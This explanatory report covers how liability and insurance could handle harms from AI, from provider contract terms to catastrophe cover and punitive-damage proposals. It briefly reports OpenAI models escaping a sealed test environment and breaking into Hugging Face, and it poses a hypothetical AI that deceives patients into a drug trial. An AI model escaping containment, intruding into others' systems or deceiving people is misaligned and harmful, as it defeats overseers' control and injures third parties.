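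The standard terms of three of the largest providers limit liability to one year's fees. The limit appears in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (November 2026 version), the Google Cloud terms (April 2026) and OpenAI's services agreement (May 2025). OpenAI's January 2026 version keeps it, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such contracts.

A large customer can try to negotiate these standard terms, but CSIS reports that even large companies routinely accept terms from AI providers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few providers offer leading models.

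The main exception to the limit is an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. All three providers indemnify customers against claims that the service infringes copyright or other intellectual property, and customers give indemnities in return. Neither kind of indemnity has a limit.

| Provider | What else has no limit | Claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|
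| OpenAI | Gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Those related to the customer's application or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
| Anthropic | Nothing else listed | Those related to the customer's inputs or data, or to prohibited uses |
| Google Cloud | Fraud and infringing the other side's intellectual property | Those arising from the customer's application or data, or from prohibited uses |

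The copyright indemnities also have exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity for a model's output does not apply if the customer modified the output, ignored a safety filter or used the output in combination with another company's products. Most businesses build a model's output into other software, so the last exception could remove much of the protection. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that it arises from such a combination. Google Cloud's additional indemnity covers a list of AI services, which includes models such as Gemini only in their generally available versions. Google Cloud gives no indemnity for services it has not fully released, and limits its liability for them to $25,000 or less.

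Copyright is a minor concern for a hospital, and none of these indemnities covers an injured patient. OpenAI states that its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating patients. Users of its healthcare product must not rely mainly on the output for decisions about a patient, or use the product to analyse heart tracings. Google Cloud forbids "High Risk Activities", which could include triage. Anthropic leaves the customer to decide when a person should review the output. A hospital that let a model rank waiting patients without human review would therefore have a weak case against any of the three companies.

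The same approach extends to AI agents. OpenAI makes users responsible for whatever its personal agents, called Dots, do and buy on their behalf.

Customers also bear most of the cost of interruptions. Anthropic accepts no liability for suspending a service, including when the law requires the suspension, as happened with Fable 5 in June. It also excludes liability for lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute. Google Cloud promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service without a similar replacement, but makes exceptions for legal, security and cost reasons.

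Google applies the same limit to ordinary cloud computing, so these limits are not unique to AI. There is also a reasonable argument for them. If 1,000 hospital groups each pay a provider $10,000 in fees, the provider earns $10 million a year from them. A shared defect that cost each group $1 million would cost $1 billion, and the limit would reduce the provider's share to 1% of that. Without the limit, the provider would in effect be insuring all 1,000 groups against its own mistakes. If its capital cost as much as the insurer's in the earlier example, it would have to charge each group about $89,200 more, nearly nine times the original fee. CSIS similarly argues that AI developers that can't price their own exposure can't be expected to take on their customers' exposure too.

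The defence is weaker for small customers. A large hospital group may be able to absorb part of a loss or buy specialist cover, but a single-office clinic probably can't do either. CSIS cites a December 2025 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which found that small and medium-sized businesses carry liabilities that neither developers nor the largest deployers will accept.

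### When the injured person sues the provider

The limit of one year's fees doesn't restrict what the patient can claim from the provider, because the patient never agreed to it. But the patient has to win the case. In the United Kingdom, according to the Ada Lovelace study, the law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product, so an injured person has to prove negligence. Courts have not yet settled how much care an AI company should take. The European Union extended its product liability rules to software in 2024 but withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

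Even if the patient wins, the provider may be able to recover the money from its customer. OpenAI's and Google Cloud's terms require a customer that builds an application to cover claims over that application. Under such terms, a provider that had to pay a patient $15 million could demand that sum from the operator. If the operator had a similar clause in its contract with the hospital group, the loss could then return to the hospital group, where it started. Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity, but a lawyer could argue that it applies to most claims, because every ranking begins with an input from the customer.

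An indemnity is worth only what the customer can pay. If the operator and the hospital group both went bankrupt, the provider would have to pay the patient from its own funds. Suing the provider is therefore most useful to people harmed by a small company's use of AI, because small companies are less likely to be able to pay.

AI losses can also fall on someone with no connection to the provider's customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sealed environment where they were supposed to be taking a security test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI at the time, so no clause limited what it could claim or entitled it to anything. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models did and for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the community's defences. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when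 CSIS wrote its paper.

### How AI developers pay their own claims

In an October 2025 report cited by CSIS, the *Financial Times* put OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, arranged by Aon. Anthropic agreed to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, from its own funds in a copyright settlement with authors.

The $300 million figure came from unnamed sources and is more than a year old, so OpenAI may have bought more cover since. It would need far more to reach the several billion dollars of cover that, according to CSIS, one large company can buy for established risks such as property damage. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models.

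Developers can also cover losses with money raised from investors. CSIS says that Anthropic has reportedly considered this for future settlements. Shareholders then take the place of an insurer. They may be well suited to this role, because an investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies can absorb a bad year at one of them. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and they have to supply the money before a claim arrives. A developer that needs to raise $5 billion just after losing a lawsuit may find few willing investors.

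### Buying cover or holding capital

A developer that wants $300 million available for claims can buy a policy or keep the money in reserve. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance each year of using up the whole amount, so the expected loss is $15 million a year. As before, capital costs 8% a year, and the insurer's expenses are 15% of the premium.

| Arrangement | Capital held | Cost of that capital | Expected loss | Expenses | Total per year |
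|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps a reserve | $300 million | $24 million | $15 million | – | $39 million |
| Insurer pools the risk with many unrelated ones | $60 million | $4.8 million | $15 million | $3.5 million | $23.3 million |
| Insurer cannot pool the risk | $285 million | $22.8 million | $15 million | $6.7 million | $44.5 million |

The policy is cheaper only if the insurer can hold much less capital than the developer would. In the second row, the insurer expects no large claims on its other policies in the year this one pays, so $60 million is enough. In the third row, it needs nearly the full amount, and the developer would pay the insurer's expenses and get no benefit from pooling. With these figures, the two options cost the same when the insurer holds about $227 million of capital.

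The third row may describe AI developers more accurately. There are only a few of them, and they face similar lawsuits over similar training methods, so a court ruling against one could lead to claims against all.

The comparison also depends on what else the developer could do with the money. Investors in a fast-growing AI company may want a return of 20% a year rather than 8%. The reserve would then cost $60 million a year, bringing the total to $75 million. Even the policy in the third row would cost less than that, though interest on the reserve would narrow the gap. This suggests that OpenAI's cover was low because insurers would not sell more, which fits Kalinich's remark about capacity.

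### What a captive changes

A *captive* is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. The firm provides capital and pays premiums, and the captive pays the firm's claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting one up, and CSIS says Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s.

CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" because it divides a developer's money without adding to it. If a developer with $2 billion moves $300 million into a captive and then loses a $1.5 billion lawsuit, the captive pays $300 million and the developer pays the other $1.2 billion. Together they have $500 million left, the same amount the developer would have had without a captive.

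Still, the partition makes it harder for managers to spend the reserve on computing power, and it can bring tax and regulatory advantages. A captive can also buy reinsurance, and any part of the risk that reinsurers accept leaves the company. But reinsurers that won't cover an AI developer through an ordinary insurer have little reason to do so through a captive.

Separate captives also waste capital. If ten developers each put $300 million into their own, the industry has $3 billion set aside, but a developer facing a $1 billion claim can draw on only its own $300 million. A shared insurer, such as a mutual owned by its policyholders, could draw on all $3 billion.

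A captive also provides no outside check on safety. An independent insurer has a reason to inspect the developer because its own money is at stake, while a captive's managers work for the company they would be inspecting. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophic risks and bar them from using a pure captive to do so. Trout works for AIUC, though the Centre for the Governance of AI and another outside organisation supported the research.

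Part of Trout's argument concerns *judgment-proof* companies, which don't have enough assets to pay for all the harm they could cause. Suppose a developer is worth $2 billion and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $50 million a year would be worth it for society but not for the developer.

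A $300 million policy would barely change this, even if the insurer priced it perfectly. The safeguard would save the developer another $3 million a year in premiums, for a total of $23 million. The people harmed would still bear most of the $10 billion.

### What lenders can lose

Lenders also lose money when a company can't pay its debts. For example, a bank that finances a data centre could lose some of its money if the building burns down or the tenant stops paying rent.

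Insurers know how to cover the building and its equipment, which are ordinary property. A lender normally requires the owner to insure the building that secures the loan. If a fire destroys it, property insurance pays to rebuild, and interruption cover replaces the rent lost during the work. The several billion dollars of property cover that CSIS mentions is a limit for a whole company. Insurers may offer less at one address, where a single fire or flood could damage everything. A lender might accept a lower limit if engineers are confident that one event couldn't destroy the whole site.

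Property insurance doesn't cover what the tenant's AI models do. If the tenant loses a huge lawsuit and stops paying rent, the insurer owes nothing because the building is undamaged. Interruption cover in a property policy usually pays only after physical damage, so it wouldn't replace the rent either.

The two dangers can differ greatly in size. Suppose a bank lends $1 billion for a data centre with one tenant. If there is a 0.2% chance each year of a fire that would cost the bank 60% of the loan, its expected loss without insurance is $1.2 million a year. If there is a 2% chance each year that the tenant stops paying, and the bank would lose 40% of the loan on an empty data centre, its expected loss is $8 million a year. Property insurance covers most of the fire loss but doesn't cover the loss of the tenant, so the bank would have to charge an extra 0.8 percentage points of interest or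 ask another company to guarantee the rent.

Having more tenants can reduce this danger, but it doesn't always. Suppose the rent is 1.5 times the loan payments, and each tenant independently has a 2% chance of failing each year.

| Number of equal tenants | Rent left after one fails, compared with loan payments | Chance that rent falls below loan payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 75% | 4% |
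| 4 | 112.5% | 0.23% |

With two tenants, a shortfall is twice as likely as with one, but half the rent keeps coming in if one fails. With four, the owner can lose one and still pay the bank. That protection depends on the tenants failing independently. If all four sell products built on the same provider's model, and each year there is a 1% chance that the provider collapses and ruins them all, the yearly chance of a shortfall is at least 1%. A lender therefore has the same reason as an insurer to ask which provider each tenant depends on.

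### Would a lender pay for redundancy?

There is no well-known example of a lender charging less because a borrower runs its AI system across several operators. Most loan agreements are private, so some lenders may already do this, but the savings are probably small.

A second operator cost the hospital group $50,000 a year and was worth about $31,400 in lower premiums and avoided losses, which left a gap of $18,600. If the group has $100 million of debt, an interest rate 0.02 percentage points lower would cover the gap.

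The lender would probably gain less than that. The second operator lowered the yearly chance of a 72-hour outage from 1% to 0.108%. Suppose one such outage in a hundred would make the group default, and a default would cost the lender $40 million. The second operator then saves the lender about $3,600 a year, which would justify a rate cut of less than 0.004 percentage points. A company that would default after every such outage could make a much better case for a lower rate. With the same debt and the same loss to the lender, the saving would be about $357,000 a year.

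A lender to a data centre could prefer its tenant's customers to have no backup. A second power supply at the site protects the rent by keeping the tenant in business. But if hospitals can switch to another provider within minutes, some may not return after an outage, leaving the tenant less income to pay the rent. The hospital group would therefore have to justify most of the cost of a second operator by the reduction in harm to patients and in its own uninsured losses.

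## Can catastrophic AI risk be insured at all?

The largest loss in the examples so far was $10 billion, which was more than the developer that caused it could pay. AI could also cause much larger losses, for example through an engineered pandemic that a model helped someone start, or a cyberattack that disables a country's infrastructure. Whether insurance can cover such losses depends first on their size.

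### How much insurers could pay

Insurers pass many of their largest risks to reinsurers, so reinsurance capital is a rough measure of how much loss private insurance can absorb. The broker Aon put it at a record $800 billion in mid-2026, according to Jimenez-Sanchez's *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (2026). This includes $144.5 billion of alternative capital, which comes from outside investors rather than reinsurance companies. Another broker, Gallagher Re, counted $648 billion at the end of 2025, according to ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (2026). The figures probably differ mainly because the brokers count different things as reinsurance capital.

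Reinsurers also need this money to pay for hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they cover. If they were willing to lose a tenth of it to one AI event, they could pay $80 billion. That is enough to cover another disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks, which cost insurers $32.5 billion at the time, or about $60 billion at today's prices.

Insurance could cover at most the first part of a loss of several trillion dollars. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reinsurers could pay 5% of such a loss, and would then have nothing left to pay claims from the next hurricane.

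After human extinction there would be no insurer to pay, no court to order payment and nobody to claim. A catastrophe that left survivors but destroyed the courts and the banks would have much the same effect. An insurer could sell extinction cover at any price and never lose money, so the premium wouldn't measure the danger. A government guarantee wouldn't help either. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that governments can't pay for existential catastrophes any more than companies can.

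Nobody knows exactly how large a loss can be insured. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies liability for AI, said in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although Weil's own paper had assumed a threshold of $1 trillion. That figure looks far too high, since it exceeds all the capital that Aon counted. Weil would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that could buy more cover.

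### The case against

Insurers have good reasons not to cover even the losses that reinsurers could afford. No AI system has yet caused a loss of tens of billions of dollars, so underwriters have no past claims from which to estimate the risk. Waiting for claims would not help much, because if the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the first would take a century on average, and by then nobody would be using the models that the insurer studied.

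AI catastrophes and severe hurricanes are both rare, but hurricanes change little from one year to the next, while a one-year AI policy may cover models that don't exist when the insurer signs it.

Insurers can plan for a maximum hurricane loss because a hurricane can only destroy property in its path, but losses from software that runs everywhere have no such geographic limit. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) warn that AI catastrophes could be global and that one could set off others. If the losses have extremely fat tails, an insurer has no finite expected loss on which to base a premium.

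Deliberate misuse makes it even harder to predict future losses from past ones. People who want to cause harm look for the weakest safeguard, copy methods that work and change them when a developer responds. A year without an attack may mean that the defences are good, or that nobody competent has tried. Insurers typically exclude biological, chemical and nuclear attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, and Trout thinks it almost certain that they would do the same for AI if the law let them.

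Competition can then make the price too low. Suppose the true chance of a $1 billion claim is 3% a year, so the expected loss is $30 million. Five insurers estimate the chance independently, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If each insurer charges the expected loss implied by its own estimate and the developer buys the cheapest policy, the winning estimate will average 1.84%, for a premium of $18.4 million. With ten insurers, the average premium falls to about $14.6 million, because the lowest of ten estimates is usually lower than the lowest of five.

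Economists call this the winner's curse. An insurer can protect itself by charging more than its estimate, but a less careful rival may then win the business. Weil argues that insurers who underprice a risk lose money on claims. Here, though, the winner has a 54% chance of going 20 years without a claim, and during that time it may seem to have judged the risk better than its rivals.

Taken together, these objections mean that AI catastrophes do badly on most of Berliner's criteria.

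### What a limit changes

Several of the objections concern the size of the harm, but a policy limit caps what the insurer owes. An insurer that sells a policy with a $1 billion limit owes at most $1 billion, whether the harm comes to $2 billion or $16 trillion. If it sells the same policy to five developers, it owes at most $5 billion after an event that involves all of them.

A limit also makes the unknown probability matter less. Suppose a cautious insurer holds enough capital to pay the full limit, and capital costs 8% a year, as in the earlier examples.

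| Yearly chance of a $1 billion claim | Expected loss | Cost of capital | Premium before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 million | $80.0 million | $80.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $79.9 million | $80.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $79.2 million | $89.2 million |
| 1 in 20 | $50 million | $76.0 million | $126.0 million |

An underwriter who can't tell whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 can charge about $90 million and be safe either way. This fits what insurers told Trout, who expects them to charge roughly 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. The cost of capital alone can explain a price of 8%, so that price needn't mean the insurer expects a catastrophe about every twelve years.

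Trout also expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million. That is less than 0.1% of the capital Aon counted, so the present obstacle is insurers' reluctance rather than a shortage of money.

The drawback, as in the example of the shared provider, is that making a disaster ten times less likely lowers the premium by only about 9%. An insurer that wants safer customers would have to inspect them and refuse to cover those that lack particular safeguards. If it pooled AI with unrelated catastrophes, it could hold less capital for each, and so charge less and reward safety more. But a severe AI catastrophe might also cause losses on its other policies and lower the value of its investments.

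### How well earlier prices held up

Insurers have priced rare disasters with little data before, and Trout examines how they did with nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism.

Insurers' record is most impressive in nuclear power. A 1981 study used premiums to calculate that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). The latest government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies an accident every four years, compared with every 200 years under the report's estimate. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers also seem to have recognised which plants were safer, because their ratings of individual sites correlated with the regulator's reports and with an industry safety index.

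The insurers' figure of one accident per 400 reactor-years was probably too high. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981 without another meltdown, and at that rate there would have been about ten accidents. Reactors became safer after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which may explain part of the gap. Premiums also include the cost of capital and a charge for uncertainty, so insurers may never have expected accidents that often. Even so, they set a price and made money. They also kept their exposure small, and the most cover they offer has not grown substantially since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

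For cyber insurance, Trout points to 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, a smaller share than in earlier years, and Trout concludes that they had priced such attacks successfully. This conclusion is too generous, because many of NotPetya's victims, including Merck, claimed on property policies. Cyber insurers did well partly because other insurers paid for some of the losses.

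Cyber insurers' losses then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, which pushed people into hurried remote work and gave criminals new openings. Trout therefore counts the losses as a failure to price pandemics, although cyber insurers still bore them.

Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well because they already modelled epidemics and held capital for them. Insurers that covered business interruption did badly because they had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

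The worst failure was in terrorism insurance. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After September 2001, they excluded it or raised prices steeply. The price per dollar of cover for O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold.

Trout concludes that insurers cope with dangers they have recognised, even if they can't measure them well, and fail with dangers they never considered. The distinction is useful, but some insurers may have considered a danger that others have not. Before COVID-19, life insurers had considered a pandemic and business interruption insurers had not. AI catastrophes may be similar, since underwriters have all heard that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but fewer may have checked which of their existing policies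 would pay if it happened. The good results in nuclear and cyber insurance also came from policies with limits or exclusions, so they support insuring the first part of the losses from a catastrophe but are little evidence that the rest can be insured.

### When nobody can pay

A developer that could not pay a judgment in full is "judgment-proof", and the threat of a larger judgment gives it no further reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to prefer the safer release.

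In Ramakrishnan's second example, a catastrophe would cause $200 billion of harm, and the developer has $5 billion.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
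| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, since they prevent $3.8 billion of expected harm for $200 million, but the developer would choose the basic ones.

This assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the advanced measures were enough to satisfy a court, the developer could adopt them for $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster, which is cheaper than $60 million. But it wouldn't spend $200 million on the comprehensive measures, even if a court required them, because taking the basic measures and risking bankruptcy would be cheaper. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to create a significant incentive to adopt both, but on these figures it does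 so only for the advanced measures.

Liability can even increase the risk. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may take reckless risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, which Ramakrishnan calls a "gamble for resurrection". Companies may also avoid investigating their products' dangers, because the results could help a plaintiff prove that they knew about them. Insurers would need those results to set a price.

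Insurance helps only up to the policy's limit. Weil concedes that for catastrophes that would bankrupt the insurer as well as the policyholder, the insurer has no more to lose than a paid auditor.

### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts award damages for the worst catastrophes beforehand, through smaller cases, since nobody could collect them afterward. Suppose an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug can't find enough volunteers and starts deceiving patients into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. Besides compensating them, the developer would pay punitive damages for the much greater harm it risked by releasing a system it didn't fully control.

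Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.
- C_P is the harm to this plaintiff.
- C_T is the total expected harm that the developer could compensate.
- E_P measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the injury would halve that risk, and 0.2 if it would cut the risk by only 10%.
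- E_A is the average of that measure over all the compensable harm.

Suppose the system had a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, a value that American regulators use, N is $1 billion. The trial causes $50 million of compensable harm: $30 million to deceived patients, for whom E_P is 1, and $20 million from ordinary scheduling mistakes, for which it is 0.2. Weighted by the amount of harm, E_A is 0.68. A deceived patient with $500,000 in losses would receive punitive damages of:

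$1 billion × (0.5 / 50) × (1 / 0.68) ≈ $14.7 million

A patient who lost the same amount through a scheduling mistake would receive about $2.9 million. Together, all the awards come to $1 billion.

Weil defines C_T as expected harm but suggests that juries could estimate it from the harm the system actually did. With that estimate, if the trial had a 10% chance of going wrong, the developer would pay $1 billion one time in ten, or $100 million on average, for a $1 billion risk. Using the expected harm of $5 million instead would make every award ten times larger and raise the average to $1 billion. But the developer would then owe $10 billion in punitive damages, about the most that Weil thinks an insurance policy can cover.

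N can also be too large to pay. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people adds $80 billion to N, even if the calculation ignores future generations. Few developers could survive such an award, so punitive damages would fail to deter them for the same reason that ordinary damages do. Some American states, including California and New York, also don't let insurance cover punitive damages.

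The proposal faces serious legal obstacles. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the deceived patient's award is 29 times the compensation. Trout calls the proposal unprecedented and doubts that it would make developers safer, since they might benefit more from spending money on good lawyers than on research.

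Trout also expects juries' estimates of N to vary wildly. Weil replies that the estimates need only be right on average, and that a regulator would have to know even more, because it must judge both the size of the risk and what to do about it. The point about regulators is a good one, but being right on average is not enough when a company can go bankrupt. If half of juries award $200 million and half award $20 billion, the average award is $10.1 billion, but a developer with $5 billion pays only $2.6 billion on average.

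The proposal depends most on smaller disasters happening first, because a system that behaves well until it causes a catastrophe never gives anyone a case to bring. Weil acknowledges this in a blog post for LawAI, and adds that if one developer's progress pushes the leading developers to move faster and take less care, liability can't make the first one pay for the harm that follows. Developers might also learn to prevent the embarrassing small failures without reducing the large risk. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil calls for courts to put heavy weight on the E terms for this reason. That would work if anyone could estimate them, but they measure how much a precaution would change the chance of something that has never happened.

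### Where a probability could come from

Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey described by Lawfare, more than 2,500 AI experts gave a median probability of 5% that AI will cause an extinction-level event, and a tenth of them put it at 25% or more. Insurers can't use these estimates directly, because they need the yearly chance of a particular loss from a particular developer.

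An expert may also have a reason to lie, particularly one who works for a developer that would pay more if the estimate were higher. Trout suggests a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will answer. In simplified form, an answer's score is:

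score = log(share of experts who gave the answer / share that experts predicted)

Suppose 30% of the experts say that the chance of some disaster is above 1%, but the group predicted, on average, that 20% would. Each expert in that 30% scores log(30/20), or 0.41. Each of the others scores log(70/80), or −0.13, because 70% gave their answer and the group expected 80% to. People who hold a view tend to think it more widespread than others do, so each expert should expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts.

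This works only if most respondents are honest and don't collude, so Trout wants independent experts to greatly outnumber developers. A developer's own answers also would not count towards the price it pays. Because the method rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, experts who sincerely made the same mistake would still be paid.

Another way to estimate losses is to give insurers a hypothetical scenario. Carpenter and colleagues describe how the US Treasury does this for terrorism. Each year it publishes a detailed imaginary attack, and insurers have to calculate what they would owe. The 2026 scenario combines the destruction of several data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. More than 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded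 $240 billion, or 30% of the reinsurance capital that Aon counted.

Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. It could reveal which existing policies would pay out after a catastrophe. Business interruption insurers could have used that information before COVID-19. But insurers in the existing exercise calculate the cost of an attack they are told to assume, not its probability. Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriters to play down the least plausible catastrophes, and it isn't clear how they would do so if nobody asks them to estimate probabilities.

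Testing models could help estimate some of the probabilities. For each route to a catastrophe, Weil would multiply the chance that a system is able to follow it, the chance that it would do so, and the harm. If those chances are 10% and 0.1% and the harm is $100 billion, that route adds $10 million to N. The sum over all tested routes is a minimum because it leaves out any that no one has thought of.

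### What the agent incidents of 2026 can tell an underwriter

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all reported incidents involving AI agents in 2026. None was a catastrophe, but some can be treated as near misses. Weil argues that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they exposed weakened safeguards and failed containment, the same weaknesses that would matter in the worst scenarios.

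Such near misses cannot replace the missing claims history, because counting them does not help an insurer estimate how often catastrophes happen. Suppose developers report 20 near misses in a year, and none becomes a catastrophe. With 95% confidence, the chance that any one of them would have become a catastrophe is below about 14%, which at 20 near misses a year allows for nearly three catastrophes a year. If developers had reported 2,000, the chance for each would be below 0.15%, which again allows for three a year. In both cases, the insurer has learned only that a year passed without a catastrophe.

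To learn more from near misses, an insurer needs to know what stopped each one from getting worse. Suppose three safeguards stand between a near miss and a disaster, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, one near miss in 1,000 becomes a disaster, so 20 near misses a year imply a 2% yearly chance of disaster. If whatever defeats one safeguard defeats all three, one in ten becomes a disaster, and 20 near misses a year imply an average of two disasters a year. Engineers can examine a reactor's safety systems to see which case is closer to the truth. Nobody yet has a comparable record of how safeguards on AI agents fail together.

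The number of reported incidents also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. A developer with good monitoring may report more incidents than a careless rival that notices none. Testers try to provoke failures, so the number they find depends on how hard they try. An insurer that raised the premium after every report would also give its customers a reason to stop reporting. To compare two years, an underwriter would need to know how many tasks the agents performed and whether anyone had changed the monitoring, the models or the definition of an incident.

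The details of an incident are more useful to an insurer than the number of incidents. A single case proves that a failure is possible, and from a good report, the insurer can learn which safeguard failed, how long it took someone to notice, and whether other customers were exposed to the same weakness. Before renewing the policy, the insurer could require the developer to repair that safeguard and have an outsider test the repair.

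## Which arrangements could carry the largest losses?

Trout expects few insurers to sell an AI developer much more than $500 million of catastrophic cover. Larger sums would have to come from many payers. Developers could insure one another through a mutual, insurers could share one large policy through a pool, and investors could buy catastrophe bonds. A government could add a backstop, a promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear. American nuclear power already combines a pool of insurers with payments from the whole industry, and several proposals for AI borrow from this arrangement.

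### How the American nuclear scheme divides a loss

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines who pays when a reactor accident harms the public. Before it passed, utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants because they could not get affordable insurance.

Private insurance pays first. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, plant owners pay a yearly premium for $500 million of cover per site. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, sells the policy. ANI's *Insurance* describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for the site, so it does not reset each year.

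If that money runs out, the owners of every covered reactor in the country contribute. CRS (2025), the research service of the US Congress, counts 95 reactors, whose owners are liable for up to $158 million per reactor per accident, or $15.0 billion in total. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the owners pay a proportional share for each reactor of the claims above the first $500 million. After an accident with $5 billion in claims, they would owe about $47 million per reactor, even for reactors on the other side of the country.

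Insurers and owners together would provide $15.5 billion. An earlier CRS report mentions a possible 5% surcharge on the owners' payments. The surcharge would bring the total to about $16.3 billion, which probably explains why the NRC puts the pool above $16 billion.

Trout and colleagues describe the government as paying whatever remains. For commercial reactors, that is too generous. The law caps the industry's liability at the sum of the two private layers and commits Congress only to consider further compensation. A $50 billion accident would divide like this:

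| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | $15.0 billion, or $15.8 billion with the surcharge |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | About $34 billion |

No American accident has yet cost enough to require the owners' payments, so nobody knows how smoothly they would arrive.

### Trout's version for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes similar rules for developers of the most advanced models. The rules would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these occurrences by the size of the loss, the technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

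Liability for such an event would be strict (it would apply regardless of care) and exclusive (victims could sue only the developer, not a company that used the model). It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance for it.

Strict liability matters more than usual if one insurer covers the whole industry. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with its competitors, so a monopoly insurer could save money by keeping the industry's standards low, as Trout points out in later work. Under strict liability, the insurer saves money only when there is less harm.

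Exclusive liability, which lets victims sue only one party, reduces the capital that insurers need to hold. Suppose a catastrophe could lead to a $1 billion claim against a provider, an operator or a hospital group, and each has its own $1 billion policy. Their insurers may need to hold $3 billion for a $1 billion loss, because none of them knows whom the victims will sue. If victims can sue only the provider, $1 billion is enough. But operators and deployers then have less reason to be careful. Trout argues that operators and deployers can do less to prevent harm as models act more independently. That may be true of an agent that escapes its developer's control, but the hospital group's nurses caught nine in ten of the triage system's errors.

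Trout defends the cap on liability by arguing that a developer can't pay more than it owns. A cap well above the developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would give victims access to more money than unlimited liability would. Trout doubts that raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less. But $200 billion is a quarter of the reinsurance capital that Aon counted, and 400 times what Trout expects one insurer to offer. A cap near that amount would need government money from the start.

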